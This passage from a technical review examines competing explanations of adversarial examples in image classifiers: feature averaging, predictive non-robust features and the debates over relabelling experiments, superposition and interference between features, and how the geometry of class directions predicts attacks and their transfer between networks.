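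A simple case shows why averaging makes a network easier to fool. Let each of two classes contain $k$ kinds of image, and let the typical images of all $2k$ kinds be vectors of length $R$ at right angles to one another. One possible network has two units, each summing all $k$ patterns of its class. It labels every typical image correctly, but a perturbation of length $R/\sqrt{2k}$ can reach the boundary by weakening all the patterns of the right class and strengthening all those of the wrong class at once. Another network has a separate unit for each kind, which stays off until its pattern reaches half strength. A perturbation then has to remove half of one pattern and add half of another, which takes a length of $R/\sqrt{2}$. With 100 kinds per class, this is ten times the length needed to fool the first network.

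The first network is vulnerable for the reason Goodfellow and colleagues gave: it adds up many small contributions that an attacker can align. But its linearity results from training, since the data allow a better network. *Feature Averaging* argues that the same training bias is a key cause of vulnerability in deep networks in general. Its proof doesn't establish this, and the features in the example above, which are at right angles to one another, are much tidier than anything in a photograph. A later section covers a refinement of the linear argument in which features that share directions interfere with one another.

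## The view that adversarial perturbations are predictive features

A classifier that adds up many faint differences is easy to fool, but it is also accurate because those differences predict the label. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) extend this point in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, arguing that photographs contain patterns that predict the class but that people don't notice or use. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a network learns these patterns along with features people recognize, such as ears and tails. An adversarial perturbation changes the patterns and leaves the recognizable features in place. On this view, the network is responding to real evidence, and its vulnerability is a fault only by human standards.

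### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho > 0$ if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[y \cdot f(x)\right] \ge \rho$$

so $f$ tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. It is $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma > 0$, if this still holds after the worst allowed perturbation of every image:

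$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

As before, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed perturbations. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition with $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$.

In the previous section's example of 3,072 pixels that differ faintly between two classes, the average brightness of the whole image is such a feature. Suitably scaled, it is 0.94-useful. An attack that moves every pixel by 8/255 lowers the expectation to about −1.4, so the feature then strongly indicates the wrong class. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white problem, the brightness of the right half is 1-useful, and the same attack lowers the expectation only to 0.94.

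The definition also allows some odd cases. Suppose a feature $u$ is useful and robust, and a quantity $v$ is zero in every natural image. Then $u + 1000v$ gets all its predictive value from $u$ and is exactly as useful, but a tiny change to $v$ can reverse it. Nakkiran (2019) calls the definition vacuous because one can build a non-robust version of any robust feature this way (*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, part of a discussion of the work in the online journal *Distill*). Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such combinations, but argue that their experiments exclude them. If perturbations changed only quantities like $v$, a network that learned from perturbations would have learned nothing useful about clean images.

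### Accuracy at the price of fragility

Ilyas and colleagues use a simple model to show how useful, non-robust features could arise. Images of class $y$ follow a normal distribution with mean $y\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much the images vary in each direction. The most accurate classifier then predicts the sign of $x^\top \Sigma^{-1}\mu$. If the directions vary independently, it weights each one by its mean divided by its variance, so a direction in which the classes differ only slightly can get the most weight if images of the same class hardly vary along it.

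In an example with two classes and two directions, the class means are ±1 along the first direction, with a standard deviation of 1, and ±0.03 along the second, with a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that gives the directions weights of 1 and 300 is 99.9 per cent accurate, compared with 84 per cent for one that uses only the first direction. But a perturbation of length 0.033 is enough to move the average image of either class to the more accurate classifier's decision boundary.

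Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training with L2 perturbations leaves the means unchanged and, for small enough perturbations, replaces the covariance with

$$\Sigma_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I + \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{4}\Sigma^2}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $1/\lambda$ grows with the allowed perturbation. The effect is to treat every direction as noisier than it is, which matters most for directions with little noise. With $1/\lambda = 0.1$, the weights in the example become 0.84 and 0.29. It now takes a perturbation of 0.95 to move the average image to the boundary, but accuracy falls to 84 per cent. The classifier's gradient also turns towards the line joining the two class means, from 88 degrees away to 17. Ilyas and colleagues offer this as a reason why gradients of robust models look more meaningful to people.

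This is the tilted boundary that Tanay and Griffin describe, except that here the tilt makes the classifier much more accurate. Experiments have to settle whether photographs are like this, and results on Gaussian data can mislead. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that, on a simple Gaussian problem, a classifier trained against an arbitrarily strong attacker can still reach perfect accuracy on clean data. Nothing similar happens on CIFAR-10.

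### Filtering the training set

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make ordinary training produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues tried this with the help of an adversarially trained network. Let $g(x)$ be that network's activations in the last layer before the logits. For each training image $x$, they started from another training image, picked without regard to the label of $x$, and used gradient descent on the pixels to find an image $x_r$ that minimises

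$$\|g(x_r) - g(x)\|_2$$

The new image keeps the label of $x$. It contains the features that the robust model uses, and whatever remains of the starting image should be unrelated to the label. A new network trained in the ordinary way on these "robustified" images had good accuracy on the original test set and some robustness. When Ilyas and colleagues built the images with an ordinary network instead of the robust one, a network trained on them had good accuracy but almost no robustness.

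The robustness is smaller than it first appeared. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 18.93 per cent at an L2 limit of 0.5. At an L-infinity limit of 4/255, half the usual size, it was 12.37 per cent, compared with 14.35 per cent under projected gradient descent. With a different robust model as the source, it was 3.52 per cent. The results also depended heavily on the choice of data augmentation (random changes to the images during training). Ordinary training on the original photographs gave 0.00 per cent at the same L-infinity limit, so filtering the data does add some robustness. But the networks trained on filtered data were far less robust than the adversarially trained ones that supplied the features, which makes it hard to maintain that the vulnerability lies in the data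 alone.

### Learning from images with the wrong labels

The second experiment is better known, and it gives more direct evidence:

1. Train an ordinary network on correctly labelled photographs.
2. For each training photograph, choose a target class $t$, either at random or by a fixed rule that sends every class to a particular other class.
3. Compute a small perturbation that makes the network answer $t$.
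4. Label the perturbed photograph $t$.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images alone, and test it on clean photographs with their correct labels.

The new training set looks mislabelled to a person. Under the fixed rule, every picture of a dog might have the label "cat". The table gives the accuracy of the new networks on clean test photographs. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

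| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

A network that learned only from what people can see in these images should do no better than chance (10 per cent for CIFAR-10) when the targets are random. Under the fixed rule it should score close to zero, because it would learn to label dogs as cats and would do the same with every clean photograph of a dog. The new networks were trained without any correctly labelled photographs, yet they classified many clean ones correctly.

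In a two-class version of the fixed rule, let a clean image have label $y = \pm 1$, visible content $r = y$ and a faint pattern $n = ay$, where $a$ is a small positive number. The attack leaves $r$ unchanged and reverses the sign of $n$, and the new label is $t = -y$. A linear classifier trained to predict $t$ therefore gives $r$ a negative weight, $-w_r$, and $n$ a positive one, $w_n$. On a clean image, its score is $y(a w_n - w_r)$, which has the right sign only if $a w_n > w_r$. For the classifier to be right, the faint pattern must contribute more to the score than the visible content, even though the visible content alone predicts the training labels perfectly.

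### Could visible features have leaked in?

A perturbation might contain faint versions of ordinary, visible features. Nakkiran gives the example of perturbing a picture of a dog so that a network classifies it as a plane. Photographs of planes usually have a blue background, so following the gradient may just make the picture slightly bluer.

The black-and-white problem shows how much this could matter. Perturbing an image towards "white" makes its right half slightly brighter. With random targets, the right halves labelled "white" are a little brighter on average than those labelled "black", and nothing else in the training set predicts the label. Given enough images, a linear classifier would learn the rule and label every clean image correctly, although the feature it uses is highly robust. Under the fixed rule, nearly black right halves would be labelled "white", so the same classifier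 would learn the rule backwards and get every clean image wrong.

Success with random targets is thus compatible with leakage, and the fixed rule is the stronger test. In their reply to Nakkiran, Ilyas and colleagues argue that if the perturbations contained only a small amount of leaked robust features, a network trained under the fixed rule would still mostly follow the visible features and predict the shifted labels, whereas theirs more often predicted the correct ones. For random targets, they cite Gabriel Goh's finding, from the same *Distill* discussion, that leaked robust features could account for a small amount of test accuracy.

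Another control replaces the photographs with static, so that the images cannot already contain features of the target class. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, first repeated the original experiment on CIFAR-10 with L2 perturbations and got 77.1 per cent accuracy with random targets and 42.8 per cent under a fixed rule. Even perturbations confined to a few pixels gave 54.9 per cent with random targets. New networks trained on static with added perturbations, again with random targets, correctly classified 28 to 33 per cent of clean MNIST digits, depending on the type of perturbation, and 26 to 30 per cent of the clothing pictures in Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, they scored about 10 per cent, which is chance. Kumano and colleagues suggest that static may be too different from photographs for anything learned on it to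 carry over. That is plausible, but it means the cleanest control has no positive result on colour photographs.

Even the fixed rule doesn't show that the patterns are unrelated to human vision, because a pattern that is faint in the perturbation can be strong in a photograph. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021), argue that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones. Their classifier, for which only non-robust features were useful, scored well above chance on images in which only robust features were useful. This would be surprising if the two kinds of feature had nothing in common. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) goes further and argues that perturbations contain features people can recognise, which would explain both why perturbations transfer between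 networks and why relabelling works.

### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran showed that some adversarial examples contain no usable features of the target class. He attacked a CIFAR-10 network $f$ while holding ten other networks $f_i$, trained from different random starting points, to the correct answer. Each step moves the image in the direction

$$-\left(\nabla_x L_f(x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[\nabla_x L_{f_i}(x, y)\right]\right)$$

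where $L_f(x, t)$ is the loss of $f$ for the target class $t$, and the second term is the average gradient of the other networks' loss for the true class $y$. The result should fool $f$ and none of the ten. Nakkiran tested these perturbations on a freshly trained network, and then repeated the relabelling experiment with a fixed rule that moves every label to the next class. In the table, "shifted label" means the label one class on from the correct one.

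| Attack | Fools $f$ | Gives a new network the same target label | Relabelled training: correct label | Relabelled training: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, L2 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations fool their target network almost every time, but they don't transfer, and a network trained on them learns only the visible, shifted association. He concludes that ordinary attacks find features, but that "bugs", faults peculiar to one network, are also abundant. His construction makes the results in the last two columns slightly more likely, because its second term adds evidence for the true class, which the relabelling then attaches to the wrong label. But the failure to transfer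 doesn't depend on relabelling, and is enough to show that such perturbations exist.

With the ordinary L-infinity attack in the table, the new network gave the shifted label more often than the correct one, so the visible features had more influence than the perturbations. It still gave the correct label 23.7 per cent of the time, about ten times as often as with Nakkiran's own perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues had found that the perturbations had more influence with a much smaller L2 limit of 0.5, and Kumano and colleagues got 51.5 per cent correct with L-infinity perturbations. The balance evidently depends on details of the attack and the training.

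Nakkiran also built a classification problem with no non-robust features in any reasonable sense. Each image is all black or all white, with pixel values of −1 or 1 plus a little noise, and one in ten has the wrong label. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, on 10,000 of these images until it fitted nearly all the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to change its answer on almost every test image. When he stopped training after a single pass through the data, the network was robust. Fitting labels that nothing in the image predicts made the network fragile, as in Tanay and Griffin's experiment with static.

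In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues accept all of this. Their paper had already noted that adversarial examples can have other causes, and they claim only that useful, non-robust features exist and are at least partly responsible for adversarial examples. If so, networks would still be vulnerable after every bug was removed. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps this distinction, using the term "adversarial bugs" only for examples whose perturbations don't add or remove features of the data.

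### Why the wrong labels cancel out

Kumano and colleagues have a mathematical explanation for why a network can learn from images that all seem mislabelled. Their first proof concerns a network with one hidden layer, trained on images that are nearly at right angles to one another. An earlier theorem shows that the decisions of such a network match those of a linear classifier whose weights are a sum of the training images,

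$$w = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda_n y_n x_n$$

with positive coefficients $\lambda_n$. The best L2 perturbation of size $\epsilon$ towards a target $t_n = \pm 1$ is then $\epsilon\, t_n \hat{w}$, where $\hat{w}$ is $w$ scaled to length 1. So each perturbation is a faint multiple exposure of the whole training set, with one class added and the other subtracted.

A second network, trained on the perturbed images with labels $t_n$ and obeying the same theorem with coefficients $\lambda'_n$, ends up with the weights

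$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda'_n t_n\left(x_n + \epsilon\, t_n \hat{w}\right) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda'_n t_n x_n + \epsilon\, \hat{w} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \lambda'_n$$

because $t_n \times t_n = 1$. With random targets, the photographs in the first sum have random signs and largely cancel, so that sum grows roughly as $\sqrt{N}$. In the second, every image contributes the same direction, and the sum grows as $N$. With enough images, the second network makes the same decisions as the first. The exceptions are test images that closely resemble a few training images, where the wrong labels still count.

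CIFAR-10 can't satisfy the assumption, because it has 50,000 training photographs and at most 3,072 directions in its pixel space can be at right angles to one another. *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (2024), by Kumano and colleagues, drops the assumption but requires a very wide network. The perturbation is again close to a weighted sum of all the training images, with more weight on images similar to the one under attack. The two networks agree on any image that is far enough from certain boundaries and on the same side of each. The required width grows with the square of the number of pixel values, and for CIFAR-10 that square is about nine million. In experiments on synthetic data with 100 dimensions, though, about 100 hidden units were enough. The proof covers only sums of raw images, and deep networks probably pass on more abstract patterns as well.

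An experiment in Kumano and colleagues' first paper limits what can be concluded when a network learns from perturbations. They trained a network on images of random noise with random labels, so it could only memorise the label of each image. They then perturbed new noise images towards random targets, trained a second network on the results, and tested it on the first network's training images. With 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 perturbed images, the second network reproduced 99 per cent of the random labels. Perturbations can therefore carry whatever the first network has learned, including memorised labels.

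In the original relabelling experiment, neither network had trained on the test photographs, so memorisation can't explain the result. The second network must have learned patterns that also predict the labels of clean photographs it hadn't seen. This is strong evidence against the idea that most perturbations exploit only a network's leftover random weights, as they do in Melamed and colleagues' proof. Perturbations that exploited only one network's leftover weights wouldn't help another network learn to recognise clean photographs.

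The experiment doesn't show whether the patterns are invisible in photographs too or only in the perturbations, and it doesn't measure how much an ordinary network's 95 per cent accuracy depends on them. It also can't explain why networks store predictive patterns in a form that small changes can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to interference between stored features, and the dimpled manifold model offers another explanation of the relabelling result. Later sections discuss both.

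### Transfer between networks

If predictive patterns belong to the data, separately trained networks should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that changes these patterns should fool them all. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues made relabelled images for a ResNet-50, trained five other architectures on them under the fixed rule, and measured accuracy on clean photographs. The more accurate an architecture was in this test, the more often adversarial examples for the ResNet-50 also fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. Five architectures are few, but Ilyas and colleagues report that the same trend line fits Nakkiran's perturbations, which don't fool other networks and can't be used to train a network to classify clean photographs.

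Geometry can explain why adversarial perturbations transfer between models, without appeal to patterns that people can't see. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos, 2018) proves that linear classifiers and certain two-layer ReLU networks often share adversarial directions if their training sets are similar. This explanation needn't conflict with the predictive-features view, because a direction that separates the classes in both training sets is a useful feature by Ilyas and colleagues' definition, whether or not people can see it.

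Li and colleagues found that transfer also depends on the networks' training task. They used supervised networks, which learn from labels, and three kinds that learn from unlabelled images. Contrastive learning trains a network to recognise altered copies of the same image, masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion trains it to remove noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation. Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised networks of different designs, but poorly between a supervised and a contrastive network of the same design. So the patterns an attack exploits depend on the training task as well as the images.

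### Do the features help with other tasks?

Li and colleagues used the same four training methods to test whether non-robust features are useful in general. They built robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 by matching the activations of robust and ordinary networks, as in the filtering experiment. They trained a network on each version with each method, then divided its classification accuracy by the accuracy the method achieved after training on the original photographs. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust version and 0.307 for the non-robust one. The two versions scored almost the same, 0.854 and 0.823, on Ilyas and colleagues' measure, which uses only supervised learning.

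Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning, and compare them to a backdoor, a meaningless mark that someone adds to training images so that a network associates it with a class. The measurements support the claim about shortcuts better than the comparison to a backdoor. A backdoor mark predicts the label only because someone put it there, whereas the patterns in the relabelling experiment helped to classify untouched photographs. Requiring a feature to help with every kind of learning is a choice of definition, since a pattern can predict the label and still be little use for filling in a hidden patch. But the result is evidence against treating non-robust features as general knowledge about what is in a picture.

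*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the argument to medical images, where an invisible but predictive pattern could matter to a diagnosis. It compares maps of which pixels matter to a robust classifier and to an ordinary one on a collection of small organ scans, and describes the robust classifier's maps as more anatomically meaningful.

*Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models outperform ordinary ones, and attributes the ordinary models' errors to misleading non-robust features. The existence of such images proves little by itself, because any two imperfect classifiers will make some different mistakes. The claim depends on the paper's causal evidence for a mechanism it calls "Spectral–Spatial Locking". If that evidence is sound, some non-robust features predict the label on average but mislead ordinary networks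 on some natural photographs, even without an attacker.

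## The view that features stored in shared directions interfere

Superposition is one proposed explanation for why a network stores patterns that predict the label in a form that a small perturbation can reverse. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles to each other. A small change to one feature then slightly changes the readings of many others, and an attacker can make these side effects add up.

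### Why sparse features can share directions

The activations of a layer are a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per unit. Many interpretability researchers think that networks represent a property of the input, such as a curve or a floppy ear, as a direction in this space. They call such a property a feature, whereas Ilyas and colleagues use the word more broadly for any function of the image.

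A layer with 512 units can have at most 512 directions that are all perpendicular to one another, but it can have far more that are nearly perpendicular. The overlap (dot product) between two random vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, which is 0.044 for 512 units.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that small networks use this extra room when features are sparse, meaning that each one is absent from most inputs. Their model squeezes the values of $n$ features, $x$, into a smaller number of hidden units, $h$, and then tries to recover them:

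$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets. Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

The simplest case has two features and one hidden unit, with $W = (1, -1)$. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, the two readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns the negative reading into zero, so both answers are right. The scheme fails only when both features are present, because they partly cancel. If each is present 5 per cent of the time, independently of the other, that happens for one input in 400, so storing the second feature is worth the occasional error. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are hidden units is never worthwhile.

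### How an attacker enlarges a small sum

With many features, the reading of feature $j$ is

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

where $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ is its direction, with length 1. The first term is the correct value and the sum is interference.

Suppose 100 other features each overlap the target feature by 0.05, and a natural image contains at most five of them, each with a strength of 1 or less. The interference is then at most 5 × 0.05 = 0.25, and an offset of −0.25 followed by a ReLU removes it. An attacker isn't limited to five features and can nudge all 100 by 0.1. This gives a false reading of 100 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5, and half of it survives the offset. If some overlaps are negative, the attacker nudges those features downwards. Nudges with random signs would typically add up to only 0.05.

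The arithmetic is the same as in the linear argument, with overlaps between features in place of weights on pixels. The attacker's gain from interference depends on how one measures the perturbation. If 100 other features each overlap the target by 0.05 and no feature may change by more than 0.1, an attacker who changes only the target shifts its reading by 0.1, and one who changes every feature shifts it by 0.6. If the limit is on the L2 norm instead, the best attack gains only a factor of $\sqrt{1 + 100 \times 0.05^2} \approx 1.12$. The gain is larger when features are packed more tightly. For 100 features spread evenly over 20 dimensions, the squared overlaps with any one feature, including its overlap with itself, add up to 100/20 = 5. An L2 attack can shift a reading $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$ times as far as it could without superposition, and the squared error grows fivefold.

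Elhage and colleagues tested this with L2 attacks of up to a tenth of the average input's norm. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. They point out that unlimited training data might not help, because superposition can be the best solution for sparse data however much there is. Their account therefore differs from Tanay and Griffin's, which attributes vulnerability to overfitting.

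They also listed other things superposition might predict. Robust models should be easier to interpret, and they should be less accurate because they have to give up features. Adversarial examples should transfer between models if correlations between features determine how networks arrange those features. But they were "hesitant to speculate" about how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition, since other theories explain that vulnerability without superposition.

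### Interventions in a toy model

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis argue that superposition may be the primary cause of adversarial examples. Using the same kind of toy model, with 100 features in 20 hidden units, they tested whether changing the amount of superposition affects robustness, and vice versa.

First, they varied superposition by changing how sparse the features were. They trained 30 models at levels of sparsity ranging from every feature always present to each feature present 10 per cent of the time. Sparser features led to more superposition and greater vulnerability. With the kind of attack Elhage and colleagues used, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99. Vulnerability dipped where the features formed opposite pairs, as in the two-feature example, so it depends on how the features are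 arranged as well as on how many there are per dimension.

Sparsity also changes the inputs used to measure vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis reply that this should work against their result, because sparse inputs leave more ReLUs at zero, where small changes have no effect.

Next, they changed robustness and measured superposition. They trained models on an equal mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these models had fewer features per dimension than ordinary models. In the pair of models they examined closely, average interference between features was about twice as high in the ordinary one. The robust models were often more robust than expected from their level of superposition.

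The measure of features per dimension was the sum of all squared weights divided by the number of hidden units. (The printed formula divides by $n$, the paper's symbol for the 100 features, but only the 20 hidden units fit the description.) The measure works if every stored feature has a direction of length close to 1. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, point out that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the result. If adversarial training shrank every weight by 10 per cent and changed nothing else, the measure would fall by 19 per cent, even though the network would still store the same features at the same angles.

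Counting the stored features avoids this problem. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) counted a feature as dropped if its direction had a length below 0.01. Adversarially trained toy models dropped more features than ordinary ones at all four sparsity levels compared. This supports Gorton and Lewis, but only within a narrow range, because Elimadi chose the sparsity levels at which the effect was consistent.

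Elimadi also tried to connect superposition with the predictive-features view by giving the toy model 30 strong features, with values multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, with values multiplied by 0.2. Adversarial training dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, and Elimadi identifies these with non-robust features. The settings almost guarantee this result. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, while an attack with a tenth of the average input's norm has a length of about 0.9 or more, which is enough to obscure any weak feature. Ignoring a weak feature also adds very little to the model's reconstruction error. The model reconstructs its inputs and predicts no labels, so its weak features are only analogous to patterns that help to classify photographs.

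### Does autoencoder error measure superposition?

Nobody knows all the features in a real image network, so Gorton and Lewis estimated their overlap indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to reconstruct a layer's activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary. The reconstruction should be less accurate if the layer stores more features in overlapping directions. They trained autoencoders on four ResNet-18 ImageNet networks, one with ordinary training and three adversarially trained against L2 attacks of increasing size. The more robust networks had lower reconstruction errors with 8, 16 or 32 dictionary entries allowed per activation.

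Gorton and Lewis write that they have no hypothesis for what else could lower the error, but it may be lower only because robust networks represent fewer things about each image. This is plausible because robust networks are less accurate on clean photographs and probably discard some detail. Suppose one network represents every image with 8 features at right angles and another uses 64, all of them active every time. In a layer with 512 units, neither network needs superposition. Yet an autoencoder limited to 8 entries can rebuild the first network's activations exactly and the second's only roughly. One could check this explanation by testing whether an ordinary compression method, which assumes no superposition, also rebuilds robust activations more accurately.

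It is also slightly unclear which network they studied. The paper lists the four stages as having between 256 and 2,048 dimensions, which matches the larger ResNet-50, whereas the last stage of ResNet-18 has 512.

Their second result for real networks is that an attack can increase the number of active dictionary entries. In the last stage, the average rose from 126 for clean images to 351 for images attacked with projected gradient descent, but only to 128 for the one-step attack. An attack that exploits interference should activate many features slightly, so the rise to 351 fits the account. But an autoencoder trained on natural images may also need many entries to describe any unfamiliar activation, even one that interference didn't cause.

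Bereska and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders but measured how evenly a network uses the dictionary. If $p_i$ is entry $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs, the number of effective features is

$$F = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\right)$$

Four entries with equal shares give $F = 4$, while shares of 70, 10, 10 and 10 per cent give about 2.6. Dividing $F$ by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition, which correlated at 0.94 with the known value in toy models.

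With this measure, adversarial training did not always reduce superposition. Networks with plenty of capacity gained effective features on simple tasks while becoming more robust, but networks lost effective features when the task was harder or they had less capacity. The pattern held for several architectures, including ResNet-18, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Bereska and colleagues conclude that these results contradict the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

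That conclusion may be too strong. Effective features need not interfere if there are fewer of them than neurons, so a network below that limit could gain features without becoming less robust. But the result undermines any general claim that adversarial training works by reducing superposition. Two measures based on the same kind of autoencoder can also disagree, so neither is conclusive about how much superposition a real network has.

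### Predicting an attack from the arrangement of features

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, avoided the problem of finding features by studying a network's last layer, where the weights that produce each logit form a direction that stands for a known class. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet computes 1,000 logits from 512 dimensions, so its class directions can't all be at right angles to each other.

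They began with an artificial task. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each of $k$ classes, and the correct answer is the class with the largest total. A linear network compresses the input into $m$ dimensions, $h = W_e x$, and then computes the logits, $z_c = w_c \cdot h$. They could recompute the correct answer after any perturbation, so they could tell whether an attack had fooled the network or changed the true class.

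To move an input from class $s$ to class $t$, an attacker has to raise

$$z_t - z_s = (w_t - w_s) \cdot W_e x$$

This is linear in $x$, so the best L2 perturbation points along its gradient:

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_t - w_s)$$

The change to input $i$ is therefore proportional to $v_i \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, where $v_i$ is the direction in which the network stores that input. In this task, the network learns to store the inputs for a class along roughly the same direction as the class itself.

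An example with three classes in two dimensions shows how superposition affects an attack. Class 1 has the direction (1, 0), class 2 has (0, 1) and class 3 has $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The best attack from class 1 to class 2 changes the evidence for the three classes in the proportions −1, +1 and −1.41. The evidence for class 3 changes most, although class 3 is neither the correct class nor the target. If class 3 has the direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, the attack does not change its evidence. So a perturbation that looks arbitrary can follow exactly from the arrangement of the features.

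Stevinson and colleagues compared the directions given by the formula with those of perturbations found by projected gradient descent. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored zero. A search method that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs scored 0.86 and 0.79 on the two larger networks.

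These figures are weaker evidence than they look, because the formula is the gradient of a linear network, with or without superposition, and projected gradient descent follows gradients. A more specific prediction is that an attack from one class to another changes the evidence for a third class only if the third class's direction overlaps with theirs. Stevinson and colleagues tested this by forcing one class direction to stay at right angles to the rest. As predicted, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

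When the network had as many dimensions as classes, they found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any perturbation size they tried. In such a network, each class can have its own direction, and the network can reproduce the correct rule exactly. Any change large enough to alter its answer also alters the correct answer. Robust accuracy in these uncompressed networks was 98.7 per cent with two dimensions and 92.0 per cent with five. The shortfall from 100 per cent may come from ordinary mistakes and inputs whose correct answer really changed. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell to 75.8 per cent for four classes, 31.0 per cent for six and 11.1 per cent for eight.

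### Transfer as shared geometry

Superposition could explain why attacks transfer between networks even when their weights are not similar. The best attack depends only on the dot products between feature directions, and these stay the same when all the directions rotate together. Two networks whose feature directions differ only by a rotation therefore have the same best attacks.

Stevinson and colleagues varied how similar the arrangements were across networks by changing which inputs tended to occur together. For each kind of data, they trained networks from different random starting points and tested whether attacks transferred across 45 pairs of networks. When the inputs were independent, the arrangements had little in common and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When the classes came in pairs whose inputs occurred together, 33 per cent did. Placing all the classes in a circle, with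 neighbours tending to occur together, nearly fixed the arrangement, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

This is a strong result for the artificial task, because only the statistics of the data changed. It also fills a gap in the predictive-features view, which holds that networks learn the same patterns but does not explain why the same perturbation should disturb them. Photographs of cats and dogs share many features, so separately trained networks may well place those classes in similar positions relative to the others.

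Image networks with a narrow last layer developed similar arrangements of class directions from different starting points, but not always. When Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a network pretrained on millions of other photographs, it made almost no mistakes on CIFAR-10, and the order of its class directions varied at random from run to run. If shared geometry at the last layer causes transfer, attacks should transfer poorly between networks from different runs. The published transfer rates come from the artificial task, so they don't test this prediction.

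### Vision transformers with a narrow layer

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the ten logits. They then attacked the networks, changing each pixel value by at most 2/255. For each successful attack, they calculated two profiles. One is how far the perturbation pushed each logit, estimated from the gradients at the original image. The other is $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$ for each class $c$, which depends only on the last layer's weights. They correlated the two profiles, leaving out the source and target classes, which would match in any case.

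| Dimensions before the logits | Average overlap between classes | Correlation of profiles | Accuracy, clean images | Accuracy, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

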